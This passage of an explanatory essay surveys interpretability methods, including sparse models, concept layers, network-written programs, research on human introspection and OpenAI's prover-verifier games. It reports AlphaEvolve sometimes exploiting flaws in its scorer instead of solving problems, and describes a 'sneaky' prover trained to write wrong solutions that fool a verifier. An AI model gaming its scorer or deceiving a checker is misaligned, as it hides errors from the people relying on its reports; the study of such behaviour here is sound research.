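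One proposal for making sparse models useful is to train one alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When researchers changed the sparse model's internal representation of the quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

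### Testing one weight at a time

A small circuit can show what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one describable use across all the text a model was trained on.

One method for interpreting a weight sets it to zero, records where the model's predictions change most, and gives those passages to a language model. The language model writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a verb of speech". The method tests each guess by restoring the weight only where the function returns true. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it in the predicted places reduces that increase to 0.002, the guess recovers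 80 per cent of the effect. A second test restores the weight everywhere except the predicted places, which should recover almost nothing. A guess passes if it recovers at least 75 per cent of the effect, this second test recovers at most 25 per cent, and the function returns true at no more than half of all positions.

| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the guess | Weights that reliably pass on new text |
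|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The drop between the columns is a reason for caution about explanations written by a language model. It found descriptions that fitted the first sample for more than a tenth of the dense models' weights, but almost none of these held up on new text. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share of weights whose descriptions held up, from 1.5 per cent in the dense story model to 9.6 per cent in the sparse one. Part of this increase may be because single weights in the dense models have so little effect that there is hardly anything to describe.

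Even in the best case, only 15 per cent of the non-zero weights had a reliable short description, compared with about a quarter of the weights with a large effect. The test also covers only when a weight matters, so someone could pass it for the type neuron's weights by writing "after an opening quotation mark" without knowing that the sign of the number shows whether the mark is single or double.

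### A layer of named concepts

Designers can decide beforehand what some parts of a network should mean, instead of hoping that readable parts emerge. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues had a network first turn a photograph of a bird into named features, such as wing colour, then predict the species from those features alone. If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the prediction changes.

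No list of features contains everything a task needs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strict bottleneck often loses accuracy for this reason, and that designers have tried to recover it by adding a side channel that carries unnamed information past the concepts. Part of each decision then bypasses the readable layer.

Guide Labs used a design of this kind for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It first labelled the training text with its Atlas system, which compiled more than 33,000 concepts, from topics such as sport to qualities such as sarcasm, and tagged over a trillion tokens in short chunks. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and produces text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right.

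For each token, the transformer produces a list of numbers, h, from which an ordinary model would compute a score for every possible token. Steerling splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is the sum of the directions of the labelled concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is, from 0 to 1. The unknown part, u, is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 further directions that the model forms without labels during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever is left. The model's last step is a weighted sum, so each token's score splits into the same three parts. In an invented example, a score of 6 for the word "refuse" could consist of 2 from known concepts such as debt, 3 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder.

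Madsen and colleagues point out that this split is exact, but it is exact only because the remainder is defined as h minus the other two parts. Any network's numbers could be split this way. The split is informative only because of how the model is trained. Training uses labels to make the known concepts active in the right chunks, one penalty to make the unknown concepts cover what the known ones miss, and another to discourage the two from overlapping. It also switches off the remainder at random, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

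One way to check the labels is to add a concept's direction to the model's internal values and see whether the text turns to that concept. A language model rated the results for 72 random concepts from 0 to 2, both for expressing the concept and for the quality of the text. After the main stage of training, adding the direction scored 1.07 for expression and 0.97 for quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. For roughly a third of the concepts, adding the direction had no effect at any strength. After further training that included practice with added concepts, the scores for adding directions rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The directions clearly influence what the model writes, but the text is worse than when the prompt names the concept.

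### Is the cost of a concept layer fixed?

The most important claim Madsen and colleagues make is that the cost of the concept layer does not grow with the model. They trained pairs of small models with and without it, in both left-to-right and diffusion versions, over a thousandfold range of computing power. For each of four budgets they estimated the loss of the best-sized model, then fitted a curve of the form

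loss = a × C^α,

where C is the computing power. A more negative α means faster improvement. It was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it for left-to-right models, and −0.053 and −0.072 for diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a small, fixed offset, not a growing tax.

However, the offset is in the exponent, so the two curves don't stay a fixed distance apart. Taken literally, they imply that left-to-right models with the concept layer improve about 7 per cent more over the thousandfold range, and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to the concept list, which is the same in every model but takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest and 4 per cent in Steerling. The small models start with a handicap that fades as they grow, so they seem to improve faster. This explanation is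 convincing, but it also makes the small models a poor guide to how much worse models with the concept layer perform once the handicap has gone.

They also fitted curves with a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If making a network interpretable permanently raised its loss, its curve would have a higher floor. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| Type of model | Floor without concept layer | Floor with concept layer |
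|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In both cases the estimated floor is lower with the concept layer. By the inequality from Dziugaite and colleagues, a restriction can't improve the best achievable model, so these estimates probably also reflect the handicap of the small models. The intervals are too wide to show whether there is a permanent penalty. For diffusion models, they are consistent with no penalty and with a penalty of about 0.5, which would mean giving the right token roughly 40 per cent less probability. Madsen and colleagues used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This forecast is fairly good, but it doesn't show how well Steerling would have done without its concept layer.

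The benchmark scores don't show this either. Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven tests, about a tenth below the average of six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The six ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. LLaDA 8B, also a diffusion model, scored 61.8. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of tests, about a quarter below the 45.4 averaged by five other models. None of the models compared with Steerling is newer than early 2025. Some of the gap must come from Steerling's smaller amount of computing power, and Madsen and colleagues attribute some of it to a training schedule that hid too many tokens and to too little mathematics and code. Separating these effects from that of the concept layer would require a plain 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

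Steerling's developers report one direct comparison, a small trial without the remainder. All of the model's output had to pass through the concepts, and the model lost so much ability that they put the remainder back. Strict bottlenecks have long had this trade-off, and Steerling avoids it by being only partly interpretable.

How interpretable the model is depends on measures that its developer chose. One of these, concept contribution, is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the remainder, ignoring plus and minus signs. It was 88 per cent before instruction training and 89 per cent after. But it includes unknown concepts, so in the "refuse" example it would be 5/6, or 83 per cent, although only a third of the score comes from concepts with a label. Ignoring the signs can also make the model look more interpretable than it is. If known concepts contribute +5,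 unknown concepts −4 and the remainder +1, concept contribution is 90 per cent, although the remainder accounts for half of the final score of 2.

Madsen and colleagues found that all four of their measures improved with computing power in the small models. Steerling itself fell slightly short of the trend on two of them, concept contribution and the match between each concept's label and the tokens it promotes. A language model graded that match at 3.8 out of 5. Instruction training then increased the overlap between the known and unknown concepts.

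The network that computes the concepts is also still opaque. It contains about 96 per cent of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. If the bank used such a network, the applicant could learn that the concept "unsteady income" had counted against her, but not how the network had decided that her income was unsteady. A concept can also carry information that its label doesn't mention, which researchers call concept leakage. If "unsteady income" were more active for applicants from certain postcodes, the breakdown would give the concept's effect correctly without showing that it partly reflected where the applicant lived.

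### Programs that networks write

A network can also write the interpretable model and then take no part in the decisions. The bank could ask a language model for a twenty-line scoring program, test it on past loans, have the model revise it, and then run only the program. The language model's opacity would no longer matter, just as it never mattered how an expert thought of a rule. A chain of thought is different because the network that writes it also gives the answer.

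Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works roughly like this. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*, the system keeps a pool of programs, has language models suggest changes, runs every new version through an automatic scorer, and builds on the best ones. One of its tasks was to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres without leaving machines that have spare memory but no processor capacity, or the reverse. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the winning program scores the machine as

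−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and higher is better. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the program prefers machines where the job uses both resources in proportion. A machine with c = 0.2 and m = 0.2 scores −2.4, and one with c = 0.1 and m = 0.4 scores −4.75. Google reports that this formula recovers 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources on average. It chose the formula over a neural network trained for the job because the formula performed better, and because engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and fix it. These are the company's own figures, but they describe a case where the readable model cost no accuracy.

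In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model received a game's rules in words, with some sample play, and wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves and works out the result of each. An ordinary search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. This method played at least as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine out of ten games. People can read the program's rules, but as with Deep Blue, individual moves can still be hard to follow.

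The method needs a scorer, and the program will be only as good as the scorer. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, but it sometimes exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. A person can at least look for such tricks in a program. The bank would score programs against past loans, so a program could pick up the same kind of mistake as the pneumonia rule about asthma.

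It also needs a task simple enough for a manageable program to do. A program that works with photographs usually has to call a neural network to find the objects. ViperGPT, a 2023 system, could work out how many muffins each child should get by writing a program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. Anyone can check the division, but the muffin detector is still a neural network. A network can also write rules and still make the decisions itself, as GPT-6 Astra did when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games.

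### What the bank would get for its money

| Route | What a person can read | What stays opaque | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules extracted from a network | A set of rules or a tree that imitates the network | The network, if it still makes the decisions | Some wrong explanations, or the tree's lower accuracy if it decides instead |
| Weight-sparse training | Complete circuits for simple tasks | Most of what the model does on other text | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for the same ability |
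| A concept layer | Named contributions to each token's score | How the network computes the concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder | Labels for the training text, and a loss of accuracy that nobody has measured well at full size |
| A program written by a network | The whole decision, if the program is short and calls no network | How the network came up with the program | A search over many programs, and only for tasks with a scorer and a manageable program |

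Suppose the loan applicant wants to know whether her postcode affected the decision. An extracted tree may leave out postcode because it changes few decisions, and a concept layer may include it in "unsteady income" without showing it separately. With a short program, the bank can look for postcode among the inputs and, if it isn't there, check that no other input stands in for it. That makes the written program the best trade-off of the four for loans. If the decision depends on a long letter from the applicant, the bank probably needs a language model to read it, and then only weight-sparse training offers a way to trace the postcode through the network itself. Today's sparse models can handle simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark, but they are far too weak to judge a letter.

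## How well do people explain their own decisions?

A loan officer can judge a letter, and when an applicant asks why he refused her, he can answer in plain words. This is the main reason to think people are easier to interpret than neural networks. But the applicant can rely on his answer only if it is faithful to how he decided. If he says her income looked unsteady when he refused her because of her postcode, she may spend a year steadying her income and be refused again. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people can name the factors behind their own decisions. The early results were discouraging, but more careful measurements in 2025 showed that people know a good deal about how they make simple choices.

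### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known experiment, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When he asked directly whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

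In another experiment, closer to lending, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file about someone applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts in it: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Different readers saw different versions, so the researchers could measure each fact's actual effect by comparing average ratings.

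The readers reported very accurately how facts in the file affected their ratings of intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between reported and actual effects. Their reports were inaccurate for the other three ratings, where the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. A separate group who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports and were about as accurate on all four ratings.

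Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgement, using theories that everyone in their culture shares, rather than by looking back at how they made it. Everybody knows that good grades suggest intelligence, so readers and guessers both got that right. Few people think that expecting to meet a stranger makes them like that person more, although psychologists had found that it does.

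If this is right, the officer's remark about income is weak evidence that income decided the matter. Unsteady income is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, so he will mention it if it was the real reason, but he may well mention it even if the real reason was her postcode, and he could sincerely believe what he says.

Nisbett and Wilson said they had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the review of earlier research was selective and that the results could reflect demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter expects or would find acceptable. Nisbett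 and Wilson had already conceded that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Adair and Spinner also objected to the comparison with outside guessers, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If a cook burns her hand on a stove, she and a bystander will both name the stove as the cause of her pain, but only she felt it. A later reanalysis of the crisis-centre experiment found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own thinking. No analysis could show how the spilled coffee affected any particular reader, however, because each woman read only one version of the file. The researchers knew only the average effect, so a woman who said that the coffee made no difference to her could have been right.

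*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more philosophical objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might truthfully report that she compared four pairs and found the last one softest, even if its position made it seem softest. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the loan applicant. If her postcode made the officer see an ordinary income as unsteady, his remark would describe his thinking correctly but leave out the factor she needed to know about. Concept leakage causes the same problem in neural networks.

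### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Some shoppers would have picked the same stockings even if they had not been on the right, and nobody could tell which shoppers these were. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who give reasons that cannot be true. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter put the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

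The 118 people in the analysis noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, as they happened. Adding every swap that people claimed in later interviews to have noticed raises the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People were no better at noticing when the two women looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swaps choice blindness.

After the photographs were swapped, most participants justified the choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong woman had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, which can't have been a reason for the original choice. But a few explanations fitted only the woman originally chosen, such as praise for her smile when the woman in the new photograph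 looked solemn, so participants sometimes still gave their real reason after a swap.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. In those interviews, the researchers described an experiment with swapped photographs to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84 per cent of them were confident they would have spotted the trick. Johansson and colleagues accept that most people would have caught the swaps immediately if told to look for them, so the result applies to people who have no reason to be suspicious.

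The effect also occurs when people choose things other than faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) switched jams and teas after people had chosen a favourite, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) extended the method to investments and pensions. They report that in earlier studies many people failed to notice switches even when researchers took attention and engagement into account.

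A listener can't use the detail or confidence of the officer's explanation to judge whether it is true, because invented reasons can sound just as detailed and confident as real ones. That doesn't mean people usually invent their reasons. To find out how often ordinary reasons are right, researchers need some independent way of knowing what drove a person's choices.

### Comparing reported weights with actual ones

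Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, inferred how much each attribute counted in people's decisions from the choices themselves. In five studies with 1,144 people, the decision-makers chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described both options by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, the decision-makers reported how much each attribute had counted. They hadn't been told to expect this question, but the instructions had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing.

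The basic model gives each option a value,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is how the option rates on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight that this person gives the attribute, from −1 to 1. The chance of choosing home A over home B is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where β is how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. If A is worth 0.3 more than B and β is 5, the person chooses A about 82 per cent of the time. The researchers had a computer find the weights that best accounted for each person's 100 choices.

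Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts. Some people look at only one attribute, some give equal weight to everything they care about, and others note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weighs and adds up all the attributes, but only 40 per cent of these participants did. Those researchers had therefore often compared people's reports with the wrong account of how they had chosen. Morris and colleagues tested their method on artificial choosers whose weights they had set, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

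Their main measure of how well a person knows her own weights is the correlation between the weights she reports and the fitted ones. To see what produces a high score, suppose the loan officer had taken a similar test with four factors.

| Factor | Actual weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Existing debt | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Prosperity of the postcode | 0.2 | 0 |
| Years in current job | 0 | 0.3 |

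The actual weights average 0.1 and the reported ones 0.15. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.6, −0.6, 0.1 and −0.1 for the actual weights, and 0.45, −0.45, −0.15 and 0.15 for the reported ones. Multiplying the two differences in each row and adding the products gives 0.51. The squared differences add up to 0.74 for the actual weights and 0.45 for the reported ones. Dividing 0.51 by √(0.74 × 0.45), or 0.577, gives a correlation of 0.88.

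The score is high because the officer is roughly right about the two largest weights. But he says postcode doesn't matter, although moving an applicant from the poorest postcode to the richest helps her as much as moving her two-sevenths of the way up the income scale. He also says he considers years in the job, which have no effect on his decisions. A high correlation therefore shows that people know roughly how they decide, but not that their account is complete.

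The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. People did much better on homes than experts expected. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32.

The figures for homes partly reflect how easy the question was for some people. Someone who considered only size has a weight of 1 for size and 0 for everything else, so she gets a perfect correlation just by naming size. About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, compared with 15 per cent in the study of films. Excluding everyone who used a single attribute lowers the averages to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, a smaller drop than one might expect.

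People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly said which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. The experts had predicted people's accuracy almost exactly.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the test that Nisbett and Wilson had used against introspection. New participants watched all 100 choices made by an earlier participant, and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. Their average correlations were roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than those of the people who had made the choices. Those people therefore knew something that a motivated observer couldn't infer. Introspection is the obvious explanation, but they may also have drawn on memories or beliefs about themselves that the observers lacked. Two findings count against this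 second explanation: people with more experience of renting homes or watching films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched.

However, the conditions favoured accurate reports. The table named every attribute, while a loan officer might react to an accent or a spelling mistake without thinking of it as a factor. Participants also had little at stake and nothing to hide. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate, or less frank, where social prejudice is involved, which is when an applicant most needs a faithful explanation. Accuracy also varied between people, from almost perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including how introspective people said they were.

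A bank could have a loan officer judge a hundred invented applications in which postcode varies independently of income, then fit a simple model to his decisions, as researchers do with neural networks. Using his past files would be less reliable, because rich applicants tend to live in rich postcodes, which makes the effects of income and postcode hard to separate. The fitted model may still miss changes in his mood or unusual combinations of factors.

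These results are the best available support for placing people in the middle of the interpretability axis, if that axis measures how faithful explanations are. The reasons people give for choosing from a table are mostly accurate, while a rule list's reasons are always accurate and an ordinary network provides none. Language models also produce explanations, and researchers have since tested them in much the same way.

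### What giving reasons does to the decision

Requiring bank officers to explain every refusal might change their decisions. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, found that analysing one's reasons can make decisions worse. Students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Those who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing between college courses also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

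Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, and then base their choice on it. A student may be able to say that a jam is lumpy but not what makes it taste good, so she gives lumpiness too much weight. Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and a demand for reasons can push them into using only what they can tell. This would be a human version of the legibility tax. The evidence is limited, though, because agreement with experts is a questionable measure of whether a student has picked a jam she likes.

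Studies of learning have found that explaining material to oneself improves understanding. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues had schoolchildren read a text about blood circulation and explain each line to themselves. These children learned more than children who read the same text twice, and those who explained the most understood it best. The experiment was small, with ten children in the comparison group.

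The two results are compatible because the participants were explaining different things. The children were explaining how the heart works, which involves connected facts that can be stated in sentences. If a child tries to say why blood goes to the lungs and can't, she has found a gap in her understanding and can reread the passage. The students were explaining their own reactions and had nothing in front of them to check those explanations against.

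Lending involves both kinds of task. A loan officer who has to write down why an applicant can't afford the repayments may check his arithmetic, but if he has to explain why her letter seemed dishonest, he may settle on some detail he can quote. On this reasoning, required explanations should help most with the parts of a decision that a rule could almost have handled. However, neither experiment tested people who make such decisions for a living.

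### Thinking we understand each other

People tend to think they understand how another person makes decisions even before that person has explained anything. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked roughly 1,200 people online to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood a decision-maker, either a person or an algorithm, without telling them how it worked. Half the participants gave their rating straight away. The other half first had to explain the decision process in detail, which usually makes people realise how little they know.

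| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant reoffend? | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Is this job applicant suitable? | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Does this scan show disease? | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

In a study by Bonezzi and colleagues, people at first thought they understood how a judge, a recruiter and a radiologist made decisions much better than how algorithms did. Most of this difference disappeared once they tried to explain the process. The researchers think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same.

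They tested this by telling some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that they are very bad at it. In the first group, trying to explain the judge's method lowered the ratings by 1.38 points, compared with 0.72 for the algorithm. In the second group, the drop for the judge was only 0.48, while the drop for the algorithm hardly changed. Similarly, people became less sure that they understood a radiologist after listing how they differed from one, but the same exercise with an algorithm did not make them less sure that they understood it.

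These ratings measure confidence, and the experiments didn't test how much participants understood. After trying to explain both, they still rated the recruiter 0.8 points above the algorithm, and they may have been right, since many people have sat through job interviews. But the results suggest that putting people in the middle of the trade-off picture seems natural because someone placing a loan officer on the axis may be judging how easily she can imagine being one.

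### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Zerilli and colleagues propose that a machine's decisions should be justified the way people justify their own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for explaining behaviour by what someone believes and wants, as in "We refused because we doubted that your income would cover the repayments". Zerilli and colleagues think that rules requiring a description of the network's layers instead may require more than is necessary or even helpful.

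The philosopher Scott Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the double standard argument to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI systems be more transparent. The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs support the first premise. The 2025 measurements weaken it, because people who can report most of their weights are more transparent than a scoring network that provides no explanation.

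Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. He thinks the important question is what the hidden part of the process might do. Human thinking is opaque, but it evolved slowly and works in much the same way in everyone, so we know roughly what to expect. In a well-known example, an AI system carries out an instruction by turning the universe into paper clips, which no official's hidden motives would lead him to do. Hill argues that a system with such tendencies would be more dangerous if it could give plausible reasons for its actions, because these would hide the problem.

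He makes a similar argument about discrimination. Human prejudice takes familiar forms, while an AI system might discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. An applicant might suspect that an officer dislikes her postcode, but she probably wouldn't suspect that a network had lowered her score because of the way she typed her date of birth.

Hill offers no measurements to show that people think uniformly, and in everyday decisions they often don't. Morris and colleagues found people using six different methods for the same simple task, and experts' inconsistency is one reason formulas so often match or beat them. But Hill's argument requires only that people vary within limits we know from long experience. That is plausible for loan officers but much less so for a new type of network.

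Other philosophers defend a double standard on the grounds that machines can break. Suppose a software update swaps the columns for income and debt. A person might give a reason like "Your income was too low", but here it would hide the fault, and an engineer would need to know how the system works to find it. People also have a right to privacy that networks lack, which limits how far an employer may probe their minds.

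It also seems reasonable to ask for more evidence about a network than about loan officers, because that evidence is easier to get. A bank can run its network on a million invented applications overnight, but its officers could not review that many. The extra evidence matters most when one network decides every application, because a single fault then affects every applicant. This is a reason to test machines more strictly than people, but not necessarily to require that the network be interpretable.

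Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it holds algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people whom we only imagine we understand. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, replies that this depends on the algorithm being more accurate. She also suggests that people trust judges partly because of their long and successful careers, so a good record might make an opaque algorithm acceptable too.

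The public seems to prioritize accuracy over interpretability when it has to choose. In *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,500 non-experts. Respondents wanted AI systems to be interpretable across a wide range of uses, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But if a more interpretable system would be less accurate, they preferred accuracy, and most strongly in those same situations. They were answering as members of the public, and an applicant whom the accurate system has just refused may care more about the explanation.

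## Can training make explanations easier to check?

In that survey, people preferred accuracy when they had to choose between it and interpretability. Training models to explain their answers is meant to provide both. Legibility is easier to reward than faithfulness, because a trainer doesn't need to know what happened inside the network to test whether a reader can check an explanation. In the best-known experiment, training for legibility kept a model's solutions easy to check, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only for correct answers.

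### Reasons written by people

The oldest method is to train the network to imitate explanations written by people. In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each with a written explanation of why the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A network trained on the collection learns to classify a pair and write a sentence explaining its answer.

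A 2019 method called TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) uses a fixed list of reasons instead. It treats each combination of a decision and a reason as a separate category, such as "refuse, too much debt" or "refuse, recent default", and trains an ordinary classifier to choose among them.

Both methods need someone to supply a reason for every training case. If a loan officer spent one minute on each of 100,000 past loans, the job would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work. The network would also learn to give the reasons officers write down, which may not be the ones behind their decisions.

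Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, tried to reduce the labour on a data set about customers who leave a company. An algorithm found rules describing customers who stay, and people wrote only four rules for those who leave. The resulting classifier got both the decision and the reason right for 94.0 per cent of customers, compared with 92.9 per cent using eight human rules and 75.2 per cent using none. However, a reason counted as right if it matched the one the rules had assigned, and each version had a different list of reasons. The scores therefore measure how well each classifier reproduced its set of rules, but not whether its reasons were good.

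### A game with a small checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, replaced the human reasons with a checker. Working at OpenAI, they trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge. They needed to know the right answer to each problem, but nobody had to write an explanation for it. The training goes in rounds:

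1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains on a separate set of problems. A prompt randomly assigns it a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data and start another round. Both models return to their original weights, so only the data carry over.

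The sneaky prover's role is to expose weaknesses in the verifier. If long solutions full of confident phrases get high scores even when they are wrong, the sneaky prover will produce many of them, and the next verifier will learn to mark them down. The helpful prover then needs another way to get a high score, and ideally the only one left is to write a solution whose steps the verifier can check.

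OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the wrong solutions change between rounds of training. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15, and then correctly calculated that 5 × 15 is 75. A reader can find the first error by checking the arithmetic but has to go back to the question to find the second.

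Kirchner and colleagues wanted the trained pair of models to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. They proved that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties are achievable. Real networks don't satisfy the proof's assumptions, so the experiments could only aim for an approximation.

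The reward that worked best puts being convincing ahead of being correct. The program averages the verifier's scores for several solutions to one problem, then subtracts that average from each score. Any solution that scored below the average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution that scored above the average gains its adjusted score if it suits the prover's role and loses that amount if it doesn't. The table uses invented verifier scores with an average of 1.

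| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct solution in the third row earns less than the wrong one in the second. This rule could reduce accuracy somewhat, since it penalises the prover for solving a problem in a way that the verifier can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but the helpful and sneaky solutions then developed different styles. They suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the mathematics.

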